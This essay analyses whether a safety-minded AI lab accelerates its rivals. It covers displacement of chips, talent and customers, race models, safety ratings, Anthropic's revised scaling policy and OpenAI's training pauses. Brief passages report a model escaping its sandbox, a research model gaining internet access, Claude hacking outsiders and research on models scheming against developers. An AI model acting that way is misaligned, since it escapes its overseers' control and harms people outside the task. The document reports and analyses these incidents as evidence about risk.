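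A careful lab's spending can also finance a rival. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic now pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month. Parekh argues that SpaceX, which had hoped to raise $75 billion, was able to go public in June only because of the rent from Anthropic and Google.

The rent may have made SpaceX less of a competitor, though. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that the company now makes more than half its money from renting out computing power. Musk has warned that this might be more profitable than developing new AI capabilities, and he has sidelined the image and video generator Grok Imagine. This is good evidence for the second premise, but the effect may not last. Either side can end the contracts on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX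 would then have both its chips and the money Anthropic paid it.

### Customers

Customers' payments fund research, so a careful lab that wins customers from a rival reduces the rival's research budget. But a lab can serve only as many customers as its chips allow. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran short of capacity this spring and made subscribers' allowances run out faster at busy times, while Google and OpenAI competed for the same customers. A lab in that position can't take many more customers from its rivals, and some of the customers it disappoints will go to those rivals.

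Market share is a poor measure of displacement because the market is growing. In an invented example, businesses spend $10 billion a year on AI, all of it with careless labs. A careful lab then launches a better product, total spending rises to $30 billion, and the careful lab gets 40 per cent of it. The careless labs' share has fallen from 100 to 60 per cent, but their revenue has grown from $10 billion to $18 billion. The careful lab has displaced them only if they would have earned more than $18 billion without it. If its product persuaded businesses to try AI for the first time, the careless labs might have earned less without it.

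Some customers are also rivals. According to Huxiu's article on SpaceX, xAI spent months training its own coding model on answers from Anthropic's Claude. After Anthropic cut off its access, xAI's engineers continued through personal accounts and a middleman.

### Talent

The displacement argument is weaker for people than for chips. A chip works equally well for any owner, but a researcher who joined a lab because of its caution may refuse to work for a careless one. Karnofsky's thought experiment allows for this, since he expects progress to slow only because such people would be lost. For staff who mainly want high pay or frontier research, d could be close to 1, but it is lowest for the people who most distinguish a careful lab from its rivals.

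Losing skilled people can badly harm a lab. Huxiu reports that eight of xAI's co-founders have left. It also reports that xAI's team for pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, shrank from more than 20 people to fewer than five in the year to May 2026. A careful lab could claim credit for these losses only if it had hired those people away.

When a safety researcher leaves a careless lab for a careful one, the careless lab may also lose some capabilities work. Karnofsky says companies generally want at least someone doing good safety work, so when their safety staff leave, they move capabilities staff into those jobs. He suggests that eight or nine out of ten talented people who care about safety should go to the most responsible lab, and the others elsewhere. Wiblin said he would be sad to see any company left with nobody likely to argue for precautions that take little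 money or effort.

Greenblatt's formula for software progress roughly describes how chips and talent combine. Suppose a careful lab has 20 per cent each of the field's researchers and research chips. If the lab vanished and rivals got none of its researchers or chips, progress would be 20 per cent slower and d would be 0. The table shows what happens if rivals get some of them.

| Researchers who would join rivals | Rivals get 83% of the chips | Rivals get 33% of the chips |
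|---|---|---|
| None | 13% slower, d = 0.36 | 17% slower, d = 0.15 |
| Half | 7% slower, d = 0.65 | 12% slower, d = 0.42 |
| All | 2% slower, d = 0.92 | 6% slower, d = 0.69 |

Karnofsky's prediction of a slight slowdown is plausible in the short run. If half the researchers joined rivals and progress were 7 per cent slower, a three-year advance would take almost three months longer. But once chip production has adjusted, d is only 0.42 if half the researchers join rivals, so more than half of the lab's contribution would count as acceleration.

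The table assumes that rivals use every displaced chip for research, which makes d too high. It also leaves out discoveries that rivals would have made anyway with their existing resources, which makes d too low. Such discoveries could be a large part of the total, since labs often work on the same problems. But as in the training-method example, they reduce the lab's responsibility for acceleration without weakening its rivals.

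### Whether it matters who leads

Karnofsky defends the third premise by comparing careful developers to the police. Criminals face fewer constraints, but the police usually keep order because they have more resources. He imagines that the three most successful AI companies take moderate precautions, a second group takes fewer, and some developers take none. If the leaders' AI systems run most of the economy, they can detect and stop dangerous ones. He expects the careful side to win if it has 90 or even 70 per cent of the resources, though he admits it would be a problem if the less careful companies were not behind.

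How much a careful lab helps depends heavily on whom it displaces. Suppose careful labs have 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power and careless ones have 40. A new careful lab acquires a tenth of the total, taking it from the others in proportion to what they have. The existing careful labs lose 6 points and the careless ones lose 4, so the careful share rises by only 4 points, to 64 per cent. If the new lab had taken everything from other careful labs, the careful share would not have changed.

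Wiblin objected that the worst system might decide the outcome, even if its makers have few resources. Terrorists who want help with a biological weapon can look for the model with the weakest safeguards, and a reckless company might pull ahead because it spends less time on precautions. Karnofsky accepted that biological weapons are a serious case. He also conceded that precautions by Anthropic alone would achieve little, because at least a couple of other companies would probably have models about as good.

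He therefore puts most of his hope in precautions that spread. A leading lab can make them cheap enough for competitors to copy, put pressure on other companies by attracting staff who care about safety, and tell the world how powerful models behave. Whether Anthropic is more careful, and would stay so, is a separate question. To provide these benefits, it would only need to stay at the frontier, without taking chips, money or customers from anyone. The benefits could therefore justify its existence even if it displaced nobody, provided they outweighed the acceleration it caused.

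Some people think modest precautions barely help until developers have taken enough of them, after which the chance of success jumps. If they are right, and every lab is far below that threshold, replacing a careless leader with a somewhat more careful one changes almost nothing. With a high d, the careful lab would have done little harm by speeding up AI, but also little good by being in front. Karnofsky has tried to understand the threshold view and finds it unconvincing.

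## Whether a new frontier lab speeds up its rivals

The displacement argument assumes that rivals' effort is fixed, so that when a careful lab takes some of their chips, staff or customers, they carry on at the same pace with what is left. Critics object that rivals will work faster because a new lab adds competition. The competitive response r measures this effect.

Even a modest r can cancel the effect of a large displacement fraction. In the earlier example, a lab has 20 per cent of the field's researchers and research chips, and if d is 0.65, progress would be 7 per cent slower without it. If the lab's presence also makes rivals 10 per cent faster, so that r is 10 per cent, they would lose that extra speed without it, and the field would move at 93/1.1, or about 85 per cent, of its actual pace. If r is 16 per cent, progress would be 20 per cent slower without the lab, the same as if the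 lab had displaced nobody and rivals had not responded.

### How rivals might respond

Rivals can respond to a new lab by releasing products earlier. A lab may keep testing a finished model until it fears that someone else will launch first. Customers, investors and governments then start reacting to the model sooner, even though the early launch creates no new technology.

A new lab can also attract money to the whole field. If a small company can raise a billion dollars to compete with the leader, investors may conclude that the leader can be caught, and fund a third and a fourth lab.

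Proof that a product sells is probably more persuasive. According to the journalist Karen Hao, researchers at Google and Meta became interested in large language models when OpenAI decided to sell access to GPT-3 in June 2020, but their executives invested heavily only after ChatGPT. Chinese companies also waited for ChatGPT. Anthropic has since provided more evidence of demand. In August, Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that the company was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. A rival deciding how many data centres to build can use that figure to estimate what it might earn.

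Finally, a lab's methods spread to its rivals. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI published its "scaling laws", which describe how a language model improves with more computation, more data and a larger network. Anyone with money could then estimate how much improvement it would buy. Most of Anthropic's founders co-wrote the paper. Staff also take methods with them when they change labs. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo there in favour of scaling up language models. Anthropic's policy is generally not to publish such research, but that doesn't stop staff from leaving or rivals from training on Claude's answers, as xAI did.

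### Three to five months

In a 2023 online exchange with Karnofsky, a critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had, over the previous nine months, led to two significant product features that would not otherwise have appeared and brought powerful AI three to five months closer. The critic attributed most of this to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they thought OpenAI had released earlier because of Anthropic.

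Karnofsky had suggested that one more lab makes little difference when there are many. The critic replied that there were hardly any others. Google had not been a serious competitor for months, the critic argued, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed at the level of ChatGPT for longer, and then at a basic GPT-4 without plug-ins or code execution. Anthropic had just offered a model that could read 100,000 tokens at once, and the critic thought OpenAI would now need something impressive in response.

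Karnofsky answered that it was "a big leap" from releasing a product some months early to getting transformative AI that many months early. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, research would have continued, and the established labs already had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable. Officials would have started paying attention later, which would have offset some of the benefit of the delay.

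He described two ways investment might respond to a product. If money and talent flow in at a fixed rate once the excitement begins, starting it three months early puts the field three months ahead. If investment depends on how good the best visible AI is, ChatGPT's release date hardly matters as long as GPT-4's stays the same. Karnofsky expected the truth to be in between.

The critic thought that three months was a minimum, because earlier investment, earlier hiring and AI's own contribution to research would all compound. But as Shah pointed out in the dispute over Conjecture's graph, compounding preserves a head start but doesn't lengthen it. An early release is also a smaller advance than an early discovery, so the pull-forward ratio should be lower for releases than for research. Karnofsky has the better argument on this point, though the critic is more convincing about the number of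 competitors, at least for early 2023. Neither offered direct evidence of why OpenAI released its models when it did.

Karnofsky also said that he had become much less negative about starting a careful lab than he was in mid-2022, when he worried about this kind of acceleration. After ChatGPT set off the rush anyway, he thought another lab could add much less to it, though he remained ambivalent.

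### How much difference ChatGPT made

Habryka and Christiano worked out a more detailed estimate in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka had valued ChatGPT at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and Christiano had called this unreasonable. When Christiano asked how the figure fitted into the total, Habryka reconstructed it in steps:

- Total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion.
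- It could easily have been 50 per cent higher or lower, depending on the market and on which products succeeded.
- Products accounted for about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion.
- ChatGPT was by far the biggest product, so it could plausibly account for 8 to 20 per cent of the products' share, which is $10 billion.

Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. He was happy to accept an increase of $10 billion, since it was only 2 to 5 per cent of the broader total. He guessed that a lasting increase of this size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that a single-year increase would bring it forward by less than a week. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

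Habryka's own figure was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and guessed that each dollar therefore shortened timelines three to five times as much. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between labs much worse. Multiplying Christiano's range by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, so Habryka's guess about the money is enough to explain the remaining disagreement.

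These numbers make the critic's estimate of three to five months, or 13 to 22 weeks, look high. That estimate is for Anthropic's existence, while Habryka, who was much more worried than Christiano, gave 8 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT as a whole. If Anthropic only caused OpenAI to release ChatGPT somewhat sooner, it accounts for only part of ChatGPT's effect. The critic's estimate would hold only if GPT-4 and later features also contributed a lot.

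Many things influenced investment in AI, including OpenAI's existence, the surprising success of the transformer, Google's early decision not to scale up its language models and the release of GPT-3. Christiano's original objection was that together they have to explain 100 per cent of the variation, "not 100000%", so they can't all get credit for an enormous effect.

He later corrected this. The quantity that adds up to 100 per cent is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures the typical size of the variation. Suppose AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, and 100 independent factors each push it up or down by $10 billion. Their variances add up to the total variance, since 100 × 10² = 100². But the sizes of the effects add up to $1,000 billion, which is ten times the standard deviation because many of the effects cancel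 out in practice. An effect of $10 billion is therefore easier to believe than Christiano's objection implied.

Another reader pointed out that counterfactual effects don't have to add up to the total either. If two people found a company and neither would have done it alone, each is responsible for the whole company. The same is true of a race between two labs, since removing either one ends it, but removing one of five labs leaves a race among four. So a lab can have a very large effect on its rivals if it enters second and a small one if it enters sixth, even if it behaves the same way in both cases.

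### Claude in 2022

Anthropic once had a chance to start the rush itself. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Amodei knew that releasing it could bring fame and fortune, but he worried about the consequences and held it back. In a February 2026 podcast quoted by NDTV, he said he had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, and Claude went on sale the following March.

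This is a rough natural experiment on restraint. A lab held back a product that could have started a race, and a race began anyway within about five months. The delay may still have been useful, but it was short, which fits the view that rivals would soon have done whatever the careful lab declined to do.

The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the lab should have existed. Anthropic withheld Claude from the public, but OpenAI's staff may have known how good it was. One participant in a later discussion put the chance at only about 30 per cent that a demonstration of Claude, or a rumour about one, was a substantial reason for ChatGPT's development. If so, OpenAI was responding to a model that Anthropic hadn't released. Someone else replied that OpenAI could have felt pressure from Anthropic even though Anthropic had shown real restraint. We also can't observe when OpenAI would have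 launched a chatbot if Anthropic hadn't existed.

Anthropic's restraint about the frontier did not last. In April 2023, a month after *Core views* described the delay, a leaked pitch to investors described plans for a model ten times more capable than the best existing AI, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which many programmers came to prefer for work on large codebases. That October it became the first leading lab to release a model that could operate a computer by itself. Some outsiders, reportedly including the early investor Dustin Moskovitz, had believed Anthropic had a policy against advancing the frontier. Several employees said this had been a priority for a time but never an explicit commitment.

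By 2026 Anthropic was asking for limits on every lab, instead of staying slightly behind the frontier to avoid speeding up the field, as it had before. In June Amodei called for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which would require frontier models to pass technical tests, and in September he called for labs to pace the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. A competitor can evidently make rivals more willing to agree to a slowdown as well as more eager to race, though voicing support commits a company to very little.

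### Race models and the number of labs

Game theory offers another way to study the effect of an extra lab. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

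A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins. If e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. In equilibrium the chance of disaster is

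1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding ones for better-informed teams, to an enmity of 0.5. When μ is 1, a team can gain a great deal by skimping on safety, and when μ is 5, capability matters much more.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
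| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually increase the risk, sometimes by a lot. The exception is when capability matters most and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and with five teams a weak one is very unlikely to win.

All the teams in this model have the same attitudes, so the new one can't be more careful than the rest. The model also doesn't represent time, so it shows how a new team affects precautions but not how it affects timelines.

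*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also models timing. It covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on research that makes AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Going faster also makes a catastrophe more likely, but with three labs, each one counts only a third of the danger its own research creates.

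| Racing labs | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The row for three labs is an assumption, since Gan took its figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and adjusted the strength of the competition to fit them. The other rows show how the outcome changes with the number of labs. A third lab shortens takeoff by almost ten months, cutting into the period when safety work may be most valuable. A fourth shortens it by a little over three months, and a fifth makes no difference because the labs are already spending all they can.

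In Gan's model, each new lab arrives with its own computing power and takes none from the others, so the model leaves out displacement. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume instead that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. They find that dividing the pool among more firms still increases the risk, because the firms move resources from safety to speed. So even a lab that took all its chips from its rivals could make the race more dangerous. But they also find that the entry of a cautious public developer can sometimes improve the outcome, which suggests that the kind of entrant matters as well as the number of competitors.

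Competition doesn't always produce a race. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. A firm that gets too far ahead of safety research exposes both firms to disaster. They race if the danger is low and pace themselves out of self-interest if it is high, and in between either outcome is possible. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models for a while, since a firm can then build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about other teams often increases the risk, but the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what a rival does later.

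These models also explain why Anthropic might have stopped relying on its own restraint. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows down, the other two slow down by less, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. He applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

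### Whether racing is the best reply

The displacement argument assumes that if others are racing, a careful group should race too. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, doubts this even for a selfish player. She compares three simple games, including an ordinary arms race and a game in which everything is destroyed if anyone builds. In the arms race, a player loses 1 unit by building weapons, and a player with more weapons takes 10 units from the other, so each is better off building, whatever the other does. In the other game, nobody should build, and a rival's decision to build is no reason to join in.

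In the third game, building leads to destruction half the time, so each player should build if the other builds and abstain if the other abstains. With Grace's payoffs, the chance of doom determines which game the players are in. They should always build if it is below 45 per cent, never build if it is above 90 per cent, and copy each other if it is in between.

Her payoffs treat extinction as a loss of only 10 units. If it is a loss of 100, a player whose rival abstains should build only if the chance of doom is below about 8 per cent. If the rival builds, the threshold stays at 90 per cent, because a second builder adds nothing to the danger in this game. A lab that believes powerful AI is coming regardless can therefore justify racing at almost any level of risk. But if every lab believes this, they may all race when they would all have preferred to abstain.

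Grace built a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, the rival works only on capabilities and is somewhat more likely to misuse its victory. If the careful player works only on safety, its chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to zero, and its safety work is only half as useful to the rival. The careful player should still work only on safety, because making the likely winner half safe is worth more than a chance to win with an unsafe system. Grace says the models are probably not very good, but uses them to show that the answer depends heavily on the numbers. *Against racing to AGI* reaches a firmer conclusion, arguing that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives.

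For a careful lab, the most important number in Grace's example is how much of its safety work a rival would use. If the rival ignores that work, giving up the lead achieves nothing. Anthropic would add that it can't do the most useful safety work without building frontier models. If so, a lab can't simply choose safety over capabilities as Grace's player does.

### Leads that did not last

Critics say the race so far has gone as they would expect. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander doubted a plan in which "the good people" save a lead of perhaps two years for later safety work. That plan works only if the lead survives. In the early 2010s, people worried about AI hoped that DeepMind, the first big AI company, could proceed slowly without a rival. Musk and Altman then founded OpenAI, and a few years later a group there lost trust in Altman and left to found Anthropic. Each new lab presented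 itself as the careful alternative, and each time the number of labs at the frontier grew. Alexander concluded that the leads had "just moved everyone forward together".

In 2025 another critic went further and called Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". Most of the critic's case concerns their earlier work at OpenAI. Amodei helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he insisted on training GPT-3 with all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer at once, although some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. The critic rejects the defence that someone else would soon have done the same. Google's executives had declined to pool their computing power for one giant model, and a Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vague goal. The critic guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a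 few years later.

One of Anthropic's first investors replied that the company could have raised money just as easily without investors who cared about safety, and might even have got a better price. If that is right, those investors added little to the race. An employee who joined in 2021 called the post one-sided and said many of its factual claims were wrong, adding that they would have quit long ago if the claims were true but didn't have time to go through them. Another reader thought the critic overrated speed and argued, much as Karnofsky does, against worried people staying out of AI.

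The charge of speeding up rivals is much stronger against OpenAI in 2019 than against Anthropic afterwards. When GPT-3 was in development, hardly anyone else was willing to spend so much on a language model, so d was low and many potential rivals had yet to take language models seriously. ChatGPT had already changed that by the time Anthropic sold its first product. The critic concedes that the features Anthropic introduced in 2023 and 2024 were not major advances on what others had. Since then, Anthropic's largest effect on rivals has probably come from showing how much money AI can make, which none of the estimates from 2023 include.

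## Whether the careful lab is safer, and stays safer

Even if most of a lab's progress replaces progress others would have made, and its rivals hardly respond, its being in front does good only if it is safer than whoever would otherwise be there. The *safety gap* is the chance of catastrophe if a rival builds the decisive system, minus the chance if this lab builds it. The decisive system is the first AI so powerful that its makers may be unable to undo a mistake.

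Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a rival builds the system and 15 per cent if the careful lab does, a gap of 5 points. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the careful lab builds it in a rival's place, the lab lowers the overall risk by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 points. If the lab also adds 2 points by speeding up AI, it does harm on balance. If the gap were 10 points, the lab would lower the risk by 3 points, which is more than the 2 it adds, and it would do good on balance.

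Good conduct counts towards the gap only if it makes a superhuman system less likely to escape control. Protecting customers' privacy, watermarking images and publishing long reports on every model may not do that. The lab's caution also has to last. If a lab has a 15 per cent chance each year of losing its extra caution, the chance that it is still more careful after five years is 44 per cent. Someone who expects the decisive system in five years would then count a gap of 10 points today as only 4.4 points.

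The gap also depends on how hard alignment is. A commenter on *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* pointed out that if alignment is very hard, trying a bit harder may make no difference to whether a lab's AI kills everyone. Extra care also achieves little if alignment is easy. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Alignment is | Risk if a rival builds | Risk if the careful lab builds | Safety gap |
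|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| Hard but solvable | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Beyond any lab's methods | 98% | 96% | 2 points |

Someone who thinks all three cases are equally likely should expect a gap of 11 points, nearly all of it from the middle row. Mowshowitz (2026) draws the same distinction in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its approach, and that things look grim whoever is in front if the problems are much harder than that.

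### What the ratings measure

The most detailed recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They graded on the US scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. The table shows five of the companies.

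| Company | Overall score | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | F |

Anthropic came first overall, but it tied with OpenAI on existential safety, the area closest to the safety gap. That grade covers a company's strategy for keeping very powerful AI under control, internal monitoring, safety research and support for outside researchers. The reviewers called the whole industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". Judging by the letter grades, about half of Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI comes from two other areas, present-day harms and information sharing. Much of the rest comes from governance, which could matter a great deal in a crisis.

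These grades don't measure the probability of catastrophe. The reviewers relied mostly on what companies chose to publish, so a secretive lab may look worse than it is. The institute could not verify companies' claims or assess how well they protect their models from theft, and it acknowledged that its method may undervalue safety culture. Even large errors of this kind would not close the gap between Anthropic and xAI, but they might close the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

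FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards against misuse on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held when tested, while those on Google's and xAI's failed.

The index's reviewers also credited Anthropic's technical research, including its tests of whether models scheme against their developers. Publishing such research is evidence that a lab knows more about the problem, but rivals can read it too. If they apply it, everyone becomes safer and the lab's safety advantage over them shrinks. A lab therefore can't claim full credit both for making its rivals more careful and for keeping careless rivals out of the lead.

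### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out which safeguards the company would need at each level of AI capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. This promise was Anthropic's best-known precaution, and keeping it could be expensive.

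Anthropic replaced this promise on February 24, 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least protected developers "would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* questioned making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

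This is a displacement argument. It assumes that rivals would keep going, that they would take the careful lab's place, and that the world would be more dangerous with them in the lead. Altman and Karnofsky used the same premises to justify entering the race or staying in it. Anthropic now uses them to justify relaxing a precaution. But the argument depends on the careful lab being safer than its rivals, and its precautions make it safer. Each time a lab drops a burdensome safeguard because rivals lack it, it becomes more like them, and the case for having it in the lead gets weaker.

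The company retained some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
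| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt just as cheaply | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a careless competitor close behind, the situation the displacement argument describes. There, the gap in safety has to come from the company's other plans, which include logging and analysing all critical AI development work, testing models for dangerous goals, pursuing unusual research on security, and having outsiders review its risk reports. If the company ever goes ahead despite high industry-wide risk, partly because other developers' AI would be dangerous anyway, it must publish that reasoning. If the reasoning plays a major role, the board and a trust that appoints some of its directors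 must also approve. Anthropic's July revision of the policy still had an appendix on competitors.

The index's reviewers criticized the change, calling such retreats a "moving goalpost" and urging Anthropic to reverse this one. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over whether the earlier policy had promised a pause regardless of what others did. The new policy's introduction leaves little doubt that it had, since it describes the old safeguards as binding whatever other developers did.

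Anthropic is right that a long pause could leave it with outdated models and little influence, but this argument is much weaker for a short pause. A lab that stops training for two months can still study its existing models full-time. Irving's suggestion of moving staff to safety work and resuming training if no other lab follows would also avoid most of the loss Anthropic describes.

According to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Although the lab with the strongest pledge had the most to give up, competition has made all four less willing to bind themselves.

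### Critics and Amodei's reply

On November 18, 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build such AI first. They say the company uses its safety reputation to attract investors and staff, has weakened its pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

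Soares, Irving and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying members of the coalition disagree on almost everything. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence for any one reason to distrust the company.

The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement condemning the company four months after the institute's index had ranked it first. The signatories write that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and they single it out for presenting itself as a safety company. They don't claim that it is more dangerous than the others. A lab can be unsafe and still be safer than the alternatives, so someone can endorse both the statement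 and the index. David Krueger evidently did, since he served on the index's panel and signed the statement.

Mikhail Samin, who also signed, had disputed the gap itself in 2025. He accepted that many of Anthropic's staff care about catastrophic risk and that the company needs to look as if it shares their values to keep them. But he thought it very unclear what its leaders would do when it mattered most. He considered the board and trust weak, opaque and open to influence from investors. He also accused the company of hiding non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements until criticism of a similar practice at OpenAI made it back down. He writes in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that the company lobbied against regulation and mostly did not support SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law.

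If Samin is right, the staff's good intentions are weak evidence about the safety gap, because the leaders will make the decisive choices. Some of his complaints now have partial answers. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns. On lobbying, Amodei says that the company played a key role in SB 53, a later California law, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

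Amodei made that point in October 2026, in a long reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin had listed nine reasons for doubt, including the policy change, $500 billion in computing deals, the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders.

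Amodei agreed that the letter and the comment could have been handled better. He defended the policy change as giving the company flexibility it needed, and described its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a frontier lab raises everyone's standards by showing that responsible development is possible. He then listed choices that had cost the company money. It had delayed its Mythos model, fitted strict filters against biological weapons, refused to sell to companies based in China, supported export controls and clashed with the Pentagon. According to the index, the company lost a contract in the Pentagon dispute because it would not allow unrestricted military use of its model.

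Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. The choices are better evidence than any mission statement, but not all of them bear on the safety gap. Refusing a military contract shows that the leaders will give up revenue for a principle, but it doesn't make a superhuman system easier to control. The filters reduce the risk of misuse more directly. None of the choices required Anthropic to give up its place at the frontier, which Amodei says makes the strategy work.

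### Are the rivals careless?

The safety gap also depends on how careful the rivals are, and OpenAI gave some evidence about itself this year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

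OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November its frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Between the two pauses, Altman told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Then, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk that engineers make for aircraft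 and nuclear plants. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it does not yet claim to meet that standard.

OpenAI had thus twice done what Anthropic stopped promising to do in February. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause hurt it competitively and warned that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. This is close to Anthropic's reasoning, but OpenAI still paused.

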